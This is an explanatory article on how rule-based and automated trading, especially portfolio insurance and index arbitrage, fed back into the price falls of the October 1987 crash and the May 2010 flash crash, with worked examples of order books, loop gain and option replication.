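# Feedback loops among automated trading strategies in the 1987 crash and the 2010 flash crash

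## How share and futures markets work, and how price falls can feed on themselves

US share prices fell very fast in the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. During both, many traders followed fixed rules, often with the help of computers, to decide when and how much to trade. Some of those rules responded to prices or trading volume, so one trader's sale could set off another's. Economists and regulators have argued since about how much of each fall came from this interaction and how much from bad news, fear or the sheer volume of selling.

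In 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%, in a single day. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan, found that the only comparable days since the early 1920s were the two of the 1929 crash, when the index fell 12.8% and 11.7%. Prices had been falling since the previous Wednesday. Over four trading days the Dow lost 31% and US shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3% of all shares changed hands. Prices steadied on the Tuesday afternoon after the crash but did not quickly return to their old level. The S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies, lost another 8.3% a week after the crash, according to figures the economist Peter Fortune compiled in a 1993 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston.

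The 2010 fall was smaller and far quicker. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, gave Congress the timings five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about Greece's finances had already pushed prices down, and at 2:42 p.m. the Dow stood about 3.9% below the previous day's close. In the next five minutes it lost 573 points, a further 5.5%. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day 3.2% down. Other indices moved in much the same way, and *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), put the sudden drop at 5–6%.

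### Orders, the order book and liquidity

A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which executes at the best price available when it arrives. A trader who cares more about price sends a limit order, which sets the lowest price at which to sell or the highest at which to buy. According to the SEC's investor guide *Understanding Order Types*, a market order does not guarantee a price, and a limit order may never execute. A stop order stays inactive until the price reaches a chosen level, then becomes a market order.

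Limit orders that have not yet found a match wait in the order book. Here is a small invented one, for a share that last traded at $100:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $100.50 | | 400 |
| $100.25 | | 300 |
| $100.00 | 300 | |
| $99.75 | 200 | |
| $99.50 | 200 | |
| $99.00 | 300 | |
| $97.00 | 500 | |

Someone who sells 100 shares with a market order gets $100 for each, and the price does not move. Someone who sells 1,000 shares fills all the bids at $100, $99.75 and $99.50, and then sells the last 300 shares at $99. That seller gets an average of $99.55 a share, but the best bid left for the next seller is $97. Suppose another investor had left a stop order to sell 100 shares if the price touched $99. The large sale triggers that order, which executes at $97. The price has now fallen 3% without any new information about the company.

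A market's depth is the quantity of orders waiting at or near the current price. Liquidity is broader: it is the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much, and it depends on what happens after each trade as well as on what is in the book beforehand. If new buyers had appeared at $99.75 within a second of the large sale, the stop order would never have reached $97. The economists Danielsson and Payne assess what they call dynamic liquidity by whether an incoming market order draws fresh orders at around the same price or leads traders to withdraw the remaining ones. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* makes a similar point about modern futures markets, where traders may refresh their quotes so quickly that a thin-looking book can still absorb a lot of selling. CME Group has a commercial interest in this claim because it runs the Chicago exchange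 where S&P 500 futures trade, but the mechanism is sound. However, traders can also stop refreshing their quotes, and the visible book doesn't show beforehand that they will.

Market makers do much of this refreshing. They are traders who offer both to buy and to sell, and who hold small positions for short times. They let buyers and sellers who arrive at different moments trade without waiting for each other. On the New York Stock Exchange in 1987, a single dealer, called the specialist, had the right to make the market in a given share, and in return had to keep trading orderly by buying and selling from his own inventory. The futures exchanges relied on competing dealers. By 2010, firms with no formal duty to quote prices had taken over much of this work, and nobody in the main S&P 500 futures market had such a duty.

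A duty to quote prices would not have given market makers unlimited money. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the 2010 futures trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, draws on a theoretical model by Huang and Wang in which market makers bear a cost for being present all the time, so they keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances. When a far larger sale arrives, they buy only after the price has dropped enough to pay them for the risk, so a crash can happen without bad news. The Task Force reached a similar view of 1987 from the trading data. The market had enough liquidity for a limited number of sellers, which created an "illusion of liquidity" for investors whose plans required them all to sell at once.

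### Index futures and index arbitrage

An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, so one trade buys or sells exposure to the whole market. In Fortune's example from 1992, one S&P 500 contract was worth $500 times the index. A trader who bought at 413.95 had exposure to about $207,000 of shares, and would gain $3,025 if the index rose to 420 or lose $1,975 if it fell to 410. The trader had to put up only some collateral, known as margin. Selling futures was therefore quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of separate shares, and large investors used them heavily. According to the Task Force, the S&P 500 futures traded on a typical day in 1987 represented shares worth about twice as much as those traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

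The contract at the centre of the 2010 crash was the E-mini, a smaller S&P 500 future that trades only electronically. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, a little over $50,000 at the time. Kirilenko and colleagues describe an order book in which prices moved in steps of a quarter of an index point, and the exchange filled the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Traders could see the quantities waiting up to ten steps above and below the last trade, but not whose orders they were, so a buyer could not directly tell whether an order came from a small seller or was the first part of a very large sale.

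The price of an index future and the prices of the shares behind it cannot drift far apart for long, provided traders can deal in both. If S is the current value of the index, r the interest rate, d the dividend yield and T the time in years until the contract expires, the future should trade at about

F = S × e^((r − d)T)

because someone who buys the future instead of the shares earns interest on the money in the meantime but misses the dividends. With the index at 300, interest 4 percentage points above dividends and three months to run, F is about 303. Now suppose heavy selling knocks the future down to 297 while the shares still stand at 300. An index arbitrageur buys the cheap future and sells the dear shares, and pockets the difference, less trading costs. These trades push the future up and the shares down until the gap closes.

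Arbitrage normally keeps prices in the two markets in line, but when futures selling is heavy, the same trades carry that selling into the share market. The arbitrageur adds no net selling across the two markets, because each sale of shares comes with a purchase of futures. But a pension fund that sells only futures in Chicago can still lower share prices in New York. The Task Force concluded from such links that shares, index futures and options were economically one market, though different bodies regulated them.

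### What the computers did in 1987 and 2010

In 1987 computers mostly did arithmetic and delivered orders. Firms that sold portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling as prices fall, used models to calculate how much of a client's money should be in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The New York Stock Exchange's DOT system sent orders to the trading floor automatically. But people made many of the trading decisions. Managers of mutual funds sold because their investors wanted cash back, and hedge funds and other aggressive traders sold because they expected the portfolio insurers to sell more. "Program trading" took much of the public blame, but the term is misleading here because people often decided on these orders themselves. Fortune points out that the exchange defined a program trade as an order worth at least $1 million and covering shares in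 at least 15 companies.

By 2010, programs chose the timing and size of individual orders and sent them, and the exchange's computers matched the orders without human involvement. People still chose the strategies. A mutual fund group, for instance, decided to sell a very large number of E-mini contracts and let a program set the pace according to recent trading volume. Once running, the programs could react to one another faster than anyone could read a screen. Schapiro told Congress that an order in one share could now set off automated trades in other shares and markets within milliseconds. She also said that investors traded a little over 600 million shares in New York-listed companies on the key day of the 1987 crash, and 10.3 billion on 6 May 2010.

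### Positive feedback and the loop gain

Positive feedback is a process in which a change causes further change in the same direction, as when a price fall triggers sales that lower the price again. Clack, Court and Zaparanuks (2014) define feedback loops in terms of coupling. One part of a market is coupled to another if the other's behaviour influences it, and a feedback loop exists whenever a part is coupled to itself, directly or through a chain of other parts. One of their examples is a group of traders who hedge against falls in a share index. The level of the index determines the size of their sell orders. These orders lower share prices and therefore the index, and its new level determines the size of the next orders.

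A feedback loop can also stabilise prices. When prices drop below what some traders think shares are worth, those traders buy, which pushes prices back up. To understand how a loop affects a market, we need to know which way it pushes prices and how hard.

For a loop of triggered selling, two quantities determine the strength. Suppose that each 1% fall in price triggers h billion dollars of selling, and that each billion dollars of selling lowers the price by k%. The first number depends on the traders' rules and on how much money follows them. The second depends on liquidity. A fall of 1% then causes a further fall of h × k per cent, and this product is the loop gain:

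g = hk

Start with a fall of s from some outside cause. The first round of triggered selling adds gs, the second adds g²s, and so on. When g is below 1 the rounds shrink, and the total is

s + gs + g²s + … = s / (1 − g)

Suppose the price initially falls by 2%, each 1% fall triggers $2 billion of selling (h = 2), and each $1 billion of selling lowers the price by 0.25% (k = 0.25). The gain is h × k = 0.5. The 2% fall triggers $4 billion of selling, which lowers the price by another 1%. That triggers $2 billion more, which lowers it by 0.5%, and so on, until the total fall settles at 4%. If market makers become nervous and quote for smaller amounts, so that each $1 billion of selling lowers the price by 0.4%, the gain rises to 0.8. The same initial fall then grows to 10%, even though the selling rule hasn't changed.

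| Loop gain | Fall after one round of triggered selling | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 20% |

The middle column is worrying because, after one round, a market heading for a 10% fall looks almost the same as one heading for 20%. The formula also implies that, in this simple model, the share of the total fall that comes from triggered selling equals the loop gain, g. At a gain of 0.8, feedback accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points.

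If the gain is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, because each fall triggers another at least as large. Prices keep falling until something outside the rule stops them, such as sellers running out of things to sell, bargain hunters arriving with enough money, or the exchange halting trading.

The model simplifies real markets in several ways, some of which matter a lot. It treats h and k as constants, but in the small order book shown earlier, bids were sparser at lower prices, so k rises as the price falls. It adds percentages instead of compounding them, which makes little difference for small falls but more for large ones. It leaves out buyers attracted by lower prices and assumes that each sale lowers the price permanently. It also leaves out traders who anticipate the forced sales, such as a hedge fund that knows the rule and can sell before the rule requires anyone to.

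The number g also leaves out time. Clack and colleagues simulated automated market makers that each followed a simple strategy that was stable on its own and limited the size of its position. When they added an unexpected delay to the messages between traders and the exchange, the market makers could fall into a cycle of buying and selling that made prices swing violently. This result comes from a model, so it is not evidence of what happened in either crash, but it shows that a single number like g cannot describe every kind of instability.

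### Telling feedback apart from news, imitation and panic

Prices can fall very fast without a feedback loop. Bad news can lead thousands of investors to sell at once, each reacting to the news rather than to the others' selling. On 14 October 1987, five days before the crash, a poor US trade report pushed the yield on long-term government bonds up by 0.2 percentage points. Higher yields make shares worth less by comparison, and Fortune calculates that a standard valuation formula implied a fall in share prices of about 4% that day. The S&P 500 fell about 3%. Investors' shared reaction to the news could account for the whole fall, even though some were also following selling rules at the time.

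Imitation and panic can be forms of feedback, so they are hard to separate from it. A trader who sells because others are selling lowers the price a little for the next trader who watches the market. Someone who sells out of fear when the price falls acts roughly as a portfolio insurance model does. It is therefore often useful to ask whether the loop ran mainly through fixed rules or through people's expectations. Fortune, who thought that panic explained much of the 1987 crash, warned that blaming futures-related trading might be "blaming the thermometer for the fever".

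Four kinds of evidence help investigators identify feedback loops, and one is the rule a trading strategy followed. If investigators know what the strategy required at each price, they can calculate how much selling a price fall should have triggered and compare that with the trades its users made. The rule also shows which loops are possible. For example, a program that ignores price cannot react directly to a price fall, though it may react to the extra trading volume that a fall brings.

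Selling that made up a tiny part of the market is unlikely to be a main cause of a fall, but shares of volume can mislead. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) argued that the large fund selling E-minis made less than 5% of all sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall. This is evidence against the idea that the fund's own orders drove the final plunge. It is weaker evidence if fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, because that inflates total volume without adding lasting demand. The figure also doesn't show what effect the fund's earlier sales had.

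The timing of price falls can show which market is influencing the other. In a loop between futures and shares, falls in futures should precede falls in shares, which should in turn precede further falls in futures. If futures only lead, the pattern is no better evidence of a loop than of ordinary news, which tends to affect prices first in the market where trading is cheaper and quicker. Schapiro said of the 2010 crash that share prices had followed the E-mini down, but that this alone did not show what had triggered the move. Establishing the order also requires accurate trade times. On 19 October 1987, share trades were reported so late that, as Fortune notes, the true order of events could have been the reverse of the recorded one.

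The last clue is whether prices recovered. If sellers exhausted the available buyers but the value of companies had not changed, prices should recover once the selling stops and new buyers arrive, whereas a fall caused by lasting bad news should persist. The 2010 rebound is strong evidence that most of the five-minute plunge reflected a temporary shortage of buyers, though one enormous sale could cause such a shortage without a feedback loop. The lack of a quick rebound in 1987 is more ambiguous. It is consistent with investors having changed their view of what shares were worth, but a crash can itself change that view, and prices had been very high that summer.

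## Portfolio insurance: a rule that sells after prices fall

Portfolio insurance was the most widely discussed selling rule of the 1987 crash. Investors who used it wanted protection against falling prices while keeping most of the gains when prices rose. A put option gives this protection directly, and portfolio insurers tried to get the same result by trading.

### What a put option does

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Suppose a share index stands at 200. A fund that holds one unit of the index buys a put with an exercise price of 200 that it can use only on the day the put expires. If the index ends at 150, the put is worth 50 and the fund has 200 in total. If the index ends at 250, the put is worthless and the fund has 250. Together, the shares and the put are worth the final index level or the exercise price, whichever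 is higher. The fund pays for the put in advance.

Pension funds could buy index puts on exchanges, but these suited them badly. Portfolio insurance programmes typically ran for one to five years. Exchange-traded index options lasted nine months at most and came with only a few exercise prices, according to Abken's *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, written at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta just after the crash. Owners could also exercise them at any time before expiry, a right that portfolio insurers didn't need but would have had to pay for.

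### Imitating a put by trading

*The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973) derived a formula for the price of an option from the principle that nobody should be able to make a sure profit by combining options with the underlying shares. If a trader can adjust a mix of shares and cash so that it always ends up worth the same as an option, the option should cost the same as the mix. A trader who cannot buy a suitable option can therefore hold the mix instead and keep adjusting it.

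For shares protected by a put, leaving out dividends, the formula is

S + P = S × N(d1) + K × e^(−rT) × N(−d2)

where

d1 = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d2 = d1 − σ√T

S is the share price, P the price of the put, K the exercise price, T the time to expiry in years and r the interest rate. σ is volatility, which measures how widely share returns vary over a year. The trader has to estimate volatility but can look up the other inputs. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term on the right is the amount to hold in shares, and the second is the amount to hold in Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt.

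N(d1) is the portfolio's share exposure. If it is 0.6, the portfolio gains or loses about 60 cents when the share price moves by a dollar. N(d1) falls with the share price because d1 contains ln(S/K), which decreases as S falls. The protected portfolio behaves like shares when the price is far above K, because the put will probably expire worthless. It behaves like cash when the price is far below K, because the put then gains nearly a dollar for each further dollar the shares lose. Someone imitating the put must therefore move from shares into cash as the price falls.

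For example, take a share price and exercise price of $100, one year to expiry, interest of 5% and volatility of 20%. N(d1) is then 0.637, and the trader starts with $63.68 in shares and $41.89 in Treasury bills. The total, $105.57, equals the price of one share plus the $5.57 that the put would have cost. If the share price drops to $90, N(d1) falls to 0.430. The trader's shares are worth $57.32 but should be worth only $38.68, so the trader sells almost a third of them, or about 19% of the portfolio. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms reported that under the typical model in use in 1987, a 10% market decline required sales of more than 20% of the portfolio.

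Abken simulated the strategy on real prices from September 1986. When the S&P 500 fell 4.8% on 11 September, N(d1) dropped from 0.204 to 0.119, and the rule required selling 42% of the remaining shares. By that evening the insured portfolio had lost 1.0% since the start of the month, while an uninsured one had lost 5.9%. But the index then recovered, and when the simulation ended on 1 December the insured portfolio was down 0.6% and the uninsured one was up 0.4%. The insured portfolio had sold shares cheaply and bought them back at higher prices. An investor who imitates an option pays for the protection through such trading losses, instead of buying an option at the start.

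Over a full year, the protection could save or cost an investor much more than this. In Abken's simulation of 1974, shares lost 25.9% including dividends, while a portfolio insured against any loss gained 2.2%. In 1986, shares gained 19.7% and the insured portfolio gained 9.4%.

### A simpler rule: constant-proportion insurance

Constant-proportion insurance shows the same selling with much less mathematics. The investor chooses a floor, below which the portfolio should never fall, and a multiplier m. The rule is

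exposure = m × (portfolio value − floor)

With a portfolio worth 100, a floor of 80 and m = 4, the investor holds 4 × 20 = 80 in shares and 20 in cash. If the market falls 10%, the shares are worth 72 and the whole portfolio 92. The target is now 4 × 12 = 48, so the investor sells 24 of shares. Further falls of 10% lead to smaller sales:

| Market falls so far | Portfolio value | Shares held before selling | Target | Sale |
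|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10% | 92.0 | 72.0 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Two of 10% | 87.2 | 43.2 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| Three of 10% | 84.3 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 8.6 |

After three falls the market is down 27% and the portfolio about 16%. In general, the amount the investor sells equals the exposure before the fall, times the size of the fall, times m − 1. With m = 1 the investor sells nothing, because the shares and the target fall by the same amount. With any larger multiplier, the investor sells after a fall and buys after a rise, although an investor who won't borrow has to stop buying once the whole portfolio is in shares.

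Unlike option replication, this rule needs no expiry date or estimate of volatility, and it doesn't reproduce the payoff of a put. But both sell after prices fall, because the investor can take less risk as the portfolio gets closer to its floor.

### From an academic idea to the pension funds

Hayne Leland, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea of insuring a portfolio during a sleepless night in September 1976, according to *Still a believer*, a South China Morning Post profile that draws on Peter Bernstein's book *Capital Ideas*. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, found that a 1980 article by Leland was apparently the first in print to use "portfolio insurance" for this kind of trading strategy. *Replicating Options with Positions in Stock and Cash* (Rubinstein and Leland, 1981) described the technique in a journal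 for financial analysts. Leland and Mark Rubinstein then sold it through Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates, a firm they ran with John O'Brien.

In *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a memoir of his time on the Task Force's staff, Constan recalls that the firm sold its service to the world's largest pension funds as a cheaper alternative to puts. The service would cost less than puts if share prices proved less volatile than option prices implied. Ring (1986) reported a debate on portfolio insurance at a conference that June, where the investment manager Bruce Jacobs argued that pension funds might be sacrificing returns for short-term goals. O'Brien replied that insured investors would do better over the long term than uninsured ones.

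One argument for portfolio insurance was that a protected fund could safely own more shares. The Task Force found that pension funds adopting the strategy typically did buy more shares as the market rose, reasoning that they could sell quickly if it fell. This buying probably helped push prices up in 1987, and it left the funds with more to sell later.

The amount of money managed under these rules by October 1987 is uncertain. Abken reports pre-crash estimates of $60–100 billion. The Task Force put the total at $60–90 billion, citing "various sources", and said it had more than quadrupled during 1987. Constan recalls the same range, but he worked on the Task Force's investigation, so his figure is not independent. According to the Task Force, US households owned about $3.2 trillion of shares before the crash, directly or through funds, so even $90 billion was less than 3% of that.

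### Why insurers sold index futures

Most insurers sold S&P 500 futures instead of their clients' shares. Someone who owns the shares in an index and sells a future on the same index has fixed a sale price for the shares. Gains on one offset losses on the other, leaving roughly the return on a Treasury bill. An insurer could therefore move a client "into cash" by selling futures, and back into shares by buying the futures back.

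Insurers used futures partly because they were cheaper to trade than shares. Abken's simulations used assumed trading costs of 0.33% for futures and 1% for shares. In addition, the Task Force reported that several major insurers had authority to trade only futures and no access to their clients' shares. The insurers' selling therefore went mostly to Chicago, where index arbitrageurs could pass it on to New York.

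Futures cost less to trade than shares, but their price often dropped below its theoretical level when the market was falling, which was when insurers needed to sell. On 11 September 1986 the December future went from 1.59 points above the index to 0.28 below it. In 14 of Abken's 36 simulated three-month portfolios, insurance with futures cost more than insurance with shares and Treasury bills, even after he allowed for the lower trading costs.

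The rule was also only partly automatic. According to Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, insurers ran their models periodically and then traded in batches, because constant adjustment took time and cost money. They also used judgement to estimate volatility and decide when to adjust a portfolio.

### What the rule needed from the market

Option replication works perfectly only if the trader can adjust the portfolio continuously, at no cost, while prices move smoothly. In the earlier share-price example, an immediate drop from $100 to $90 leaves the trader with shares and Treasury bills worth $99.20, but continuing to imitate the put would take $100.21. The $1.01 shortfall is the loss the trader would have avoided by selling gradually as the price fell. Under the constant-proportion rule with m = 4, a sudden 25% fall in share prices uses up the whole cushion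 between the portfolio and its floor, and a sudden 30% fall leaves the portfolio at 76, below the floor of 80.

The imitation can also end up costing more than a real put if prices swing more than the trader expected, because the trader then sells low and buys high more often or in larger amounts. Rubinstein (1985), in *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance*, defined true portfolio insurance as protection whose return depends only on where the market ends. A strategy that trades along the way can only approximate this. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) wrote that the crash had undermined two preconditions of every programme, low trading costs and continuous prices.

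Third, the rule needed enough buyers, and whether there are enough depends on how many other funds use it. A single fund with $100 million might have to sell $20 million of shares after a 10% fall. The market could absorb that easily, so the fund's manager could reasonably assume that its sales did not affect the share price, S. The formula makes the same assumption. But if funds with $60 billion follow the rule, a 10% fall requires at least $12 billion of sales. By comparison, the Task Force's figures imply that all trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 14 October 1987 came to a little over $8 billion. In terms of the loop gain, the insurers alone would add about $1.2 billion of selling for each 1% fall, and that selling would itself lower S.

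So a calculation that was correct for one fund could be wrong once many funds had made it. This danger was publicly known before the crash. Carlson quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article of 12 October 1987 on concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

Abken blamed the technique's partial failure in the crash on frictions in the share and futures markets, not on the technique. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the technique relied in part on a supply of buyers. The seller of a real put has agreed in advance to bear the loss, whereas an insurer imitating a put has to find buyers during the fall, and those buyers have promised nothing. Real puts would not have removed the problem entirely, because whoever sells a put may also want protection. According to the Task Force, some options traders hedged by selling futures as the market fell.

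### Was the rule new?

Shiller, an economist at Yale, doubted that portfolio insurance had changed investors' behaviour very much, because he thought it largely formalised what some of them were already doing. People had long used stop-loss policies, under which an investor sells once losses reach a certain size, and they didn't need a computer to see that selling shares reduces risk. Leland himself had written in 1980 that rules of thumb such as "run with your winners, cut your losses" were close to the best strategy for some investors.

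Shiller supported this with a questionnaire he sent to investors right after the crash. Of the institutions that replied, 5.5% said they used portfolio insurance and 10.2% had some form of stop-loss policy, as did 10.1% of the wealthy individuals. If the funds that bought portfolio insurance would have sold after a fall anyway, the insurers' share of trading overstates the effect of the invention. Shiller added that a published rule might even help, since other traders could understand it and profit by taking the other side.

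This is a good argument against treating portfolio insurance as the only source of triggered selling, but a much weaker argument that triggered selling was small, because informal stop-loss policies would add to the portfolio insurers' sales. The survey also counted institutions rather than money, so a few very large pension funds would barely affect its results.

Shiller allowed that publicity for portfolio insurance might have led more investors to adopt stop-loss selling as a fad. He found 6 references to portfolio insurance in a database of business periodicals for 1985 and 41 for 1986. The Task Force's finding about pension funds is harder to fit with his main argument, because funds that bought more shares in the belief that they were insured had changed their behaviour before the market began to fall.

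## How selling spread in October 1987, and how much of the crash it explains

The stock market's fall in October 1987 began with news unrelated to automated trading. At 8:30 a.m. on Wednesday 14 October, the US government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than investors had expected. Traders sold dollars and government bonds, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 10% for the first time in two years. Investors also learned that morning that members of the House Ways and Means Committee were filing a bill to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers. Speculators who owned shares in likely takeover targets started to sell them.

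The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, which had records of individual trades from the main exchanges, called these two events the triggers. It attributed most of what followed to a feedback loop between the Chicago and New York markets.

### Wednesday to Friday: the insurers fall behind

The loop seems to have been running by Wednesday lunchtime. Between 12:15 and 1:15 p.m., portfolio insurers sold futures in Chicago. This made futures cheap relative to shares, so index arbitrageurs bought futures and sold $300 million of shares, almost a quarter of the New York Stock Exchange's volume in that hour. The Dow lost 45 points. Much the same happened in the last half hour of Thursday, when the Dow dropped 53 points, and again late on Friday morning.

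The insurers sold more futures each day:

| Day | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' futures sales |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 | $0.5 billion |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 | $1.0 billion |
| Friday 16 October | −108 | $2.1 billion |
| Monday 19 October | −508 | $4.0 billion |

By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%, and the Task Force calculated that, under their models, portfolio insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion of shares, or the equivalent in futures. They had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its insurer's instructions exactly all week, and the insurer still told it over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. That case was extreme, but it shows how much the rule could require a fund to sell.

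A few mutual fund groups had a similar problem. They had promised to redeem investors' shares at the day's closing price, and on Friday investors redeemed $750 million more than the funds raised by selling stocks. Some large traders could see how much the insurers and the funds still had to sell, and sold before them.

Because of this backlog, selling could come days after the price fall that triggered it. Even if share prices had not moved on Monday morning, the insurers' rules would still have required $8 billion or more of sales because of the previous week's falls.

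### Monday, 19 October

The London market was down 10% by midday, before New York opened. In New York, traders had entered nearly $500 million of sell orders into DOT, the exchange's automatic order system, before the 9:30 opening. About half came from a few portfolio insurers whose clients allowed them to sell shares as well as futures. The rest came from index arbitrageurs responding to what looked like a record gap between futures and share prices.

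Much of that gap was an illusion, because the published index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not opened, while futures were already trading at Monday's prices. Many specialists faced so many sell orders that they did not open trading in their shares during the first hour. According to SEC figures that Carlson quotes, 95 of the S&P 500 companies, with 30% of the index's value, had still not opened at 10:00. Arbitrageurs sold shares expecting to get roughly the published prices, and planned to buy futures afterwards. When the shares opened far lower, they found they had sold too cheaply, and from about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures. Their buying pushed the futures price above the index and started a rally that lasted about an hour.

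The insurers' selling then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m. they sold about 10,000 futures contracts, worth $1.3 billion, and $900 million of shares. The Dow fell almost 9% and the futures 14.5%, although rumours that the New York exchange might close contributed to the last part of the fall. One institution, which had relied on futures until that morning, also sold shares directly between about 10:30 and 2:00, in 13 batches of almost $100 million each. Direct sales like these meant that the insurers could push down share prices in New York without arbitrageurs.

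### When futures and shares came apart

Early in the afternoon, the link between the two markets started to fail. Brokers entered orders for 396 million shares into DOT that day, and at times the mechanical printers at the specialists' trading posts could not keep up. The exchange reported some trades more than an hour late. Index arbitrage earns little on each trade, so a delay of a few minutes in a fast market can turn the profit into a loss. Many arbitrageurs stopped trading after about 2:00 p.m.

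At first this helped share prices, because less of the futures selling reached New York. The Dow climbed back to 2,000 by 2:45. But arbitrageurs were no longer buying futures while portfolio insurers were still selling them, and futures fell to 20 index points below the shares. Investors who wanted to own the whole market could now do so much more cheaply in Chicago, so they had little reason to buy shares. The Task Force called the futures price a "billboard" because everyone watching it could see it as a sign of further falls. In the last hour and a quarter the Dow lost almost 300 points, well over half of the day's loss.

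The worst fall in share prices came after index arbitrage had slowed, which is hard to reconcile with the popular accusation that arbitrage drove them down. Arbitrage had let buyers in New York absorb some of the selling in Chicago. Once it stopped, there were fewer buyers for the insurers' orders, so each billion dollars of selling moved the futures price further. In the loop gain, h × k, the failure of DOT raised k for the futures market. Share prices still followed the futures price down because people could see it on their screens.

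The same thing happened on Tuesday, in a more extreme form. The New York Stock Exchange barred member firms from using DOT for index arbitrage for their own accounts. Futures opened 10% higher, but then fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. as portfolio insurers sold. At one point they were 40 points below the index. At their lowest, futures prices implied a Dow of about 1,400, when the Dow was near 1,700.

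### Market makers and credit

The specialists had far too little buying power to stop this. The Task Force estimated that they could have bought at most $3 billion of shares at the start of Monday, much less than the insurers' backlog alone. Their net purchases came to just under $486 million. Their behaviour also varied a lot. In a sample of 31 shares, specialists leaned against the market's direction on Monday in 58% of cases and reinforced it in 26%. In a separate sample of 50 large companies' shares, 30% of specialists were net sellers that day, rising to 82% on Tuesday.

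Some specialists had probably run out of money after buying heavily in the first 90 minutes, but others still had money and chose not to buy. Their choice was reasonable from their point of view, because a dealer who buys when facing $8 billion of forced sales is likely to lose a lot of money and do little to slow the fall in prices.

Futures traders also needed cash, because those whose positions lost value had to pay more margin to the clearing house, which guarantees every futures trade. Monday's margin calls were about ten times the usual size. Carlson explains that the clearing house collected from the losers before it paid the winners, so a firm with offsetting gains and losses still had to find the money in the meantime. On Tuesday two New York investment banks waited until late afternoon for payments of about $1.5 billion, and false rumours spread that the clearing house was in trouble.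 The rumours discouraged some investors from buying futures when futures looked cheap.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced before Tuesday's opening that it was ready to supply the financial system with ready cash and credit. It lowered the overnight interest rate between banks from over 7.5% to about 7%, and officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York telephoned the heads of large banks and encouraged them to keep lending to securities firms. Citicorp's chairman said that after one such call his bank's lending to these firms reached $1.4 billion, up from the usual $200–400 million.

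This support made it less likely that unpaid margin calls would bankrupt firms and force still more sales. It didn't provide buyers for the insurers' sell orders, and Carlson notes that the markets worked worst on Tuesday. The Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour and had lost the whole gain by 12:30. It recovered while the main futures market was closed, from 12:15 until just after 1:00, and fell again when futures trading resumed. It began a lasting recovery at about 2:00, as large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares. Unlike the Federal Reserve's loans, these plans were promises to buy shares, and by the evening they totaled more than $6 billion. The Dow ended the day up 102 points.

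### How much of the selling came from insurers

On Monday, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on the New York exchange. Insurers also sold 34,500 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4 billion, of which three firms sold $2.8 billion. The Task Force put these futures sales at more than 40% of volume, while an early CFTC estimate for the same day was 12–24%.

The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The Task Force left out floor traders who dealt for their own accounts, who did about half of all futures trading. The CFTC's figure was a percentage of all contracts sold. Total volume that day was 162,000 contracts, and 34,500 is 21% of that, within the CFTC's range. The CFTC also used records from only four insurers, so it may have missed some sales by smaller ones.

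| Insurers' sales on 19 October | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion of futures | Futures trading, leaving out floor traders' own dealing | Over 40% |
| $4 billion of futures | All S&P 500 futures trading | 21% |
| Almost $2 billion of shares | All sales on the New York exchange | About 9% |
| About $6 billion of both | All sales in both markets | About 15% |

The first row is the best guide to pressure on futures prices, because floor traders mostly pass contracts on and add little lasting demand. The last row is a fairer guide to the stock market as a whole. By that measure, other people did about 85% of the selling, although some of them were index arbitrageurs passing on the insurers' sales or traders trying to sell before the insurers did.

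The insurers also sold much less than the $20–30 billion that the Task Force estimated their formulas called for over the week. Their slowness probably made the fall smaller, but it also left a backlog of sales for other traders to fear.

### The official inquiries disagree

Roberta Karmel, a law professor and former SEC commissioner, compared the official reports in an article that Grundfest (1988), in *October 19*, circulated with a bibliography of work on the crash. Joseph Grundfest was himself an SEC commissioner at the time. Karmel found that regulators and exchanges tended to blame one another. She thought all the reports were biased, though not necessarily wrong. (She was a director of the New York exchange, so the same caution applies to her.)

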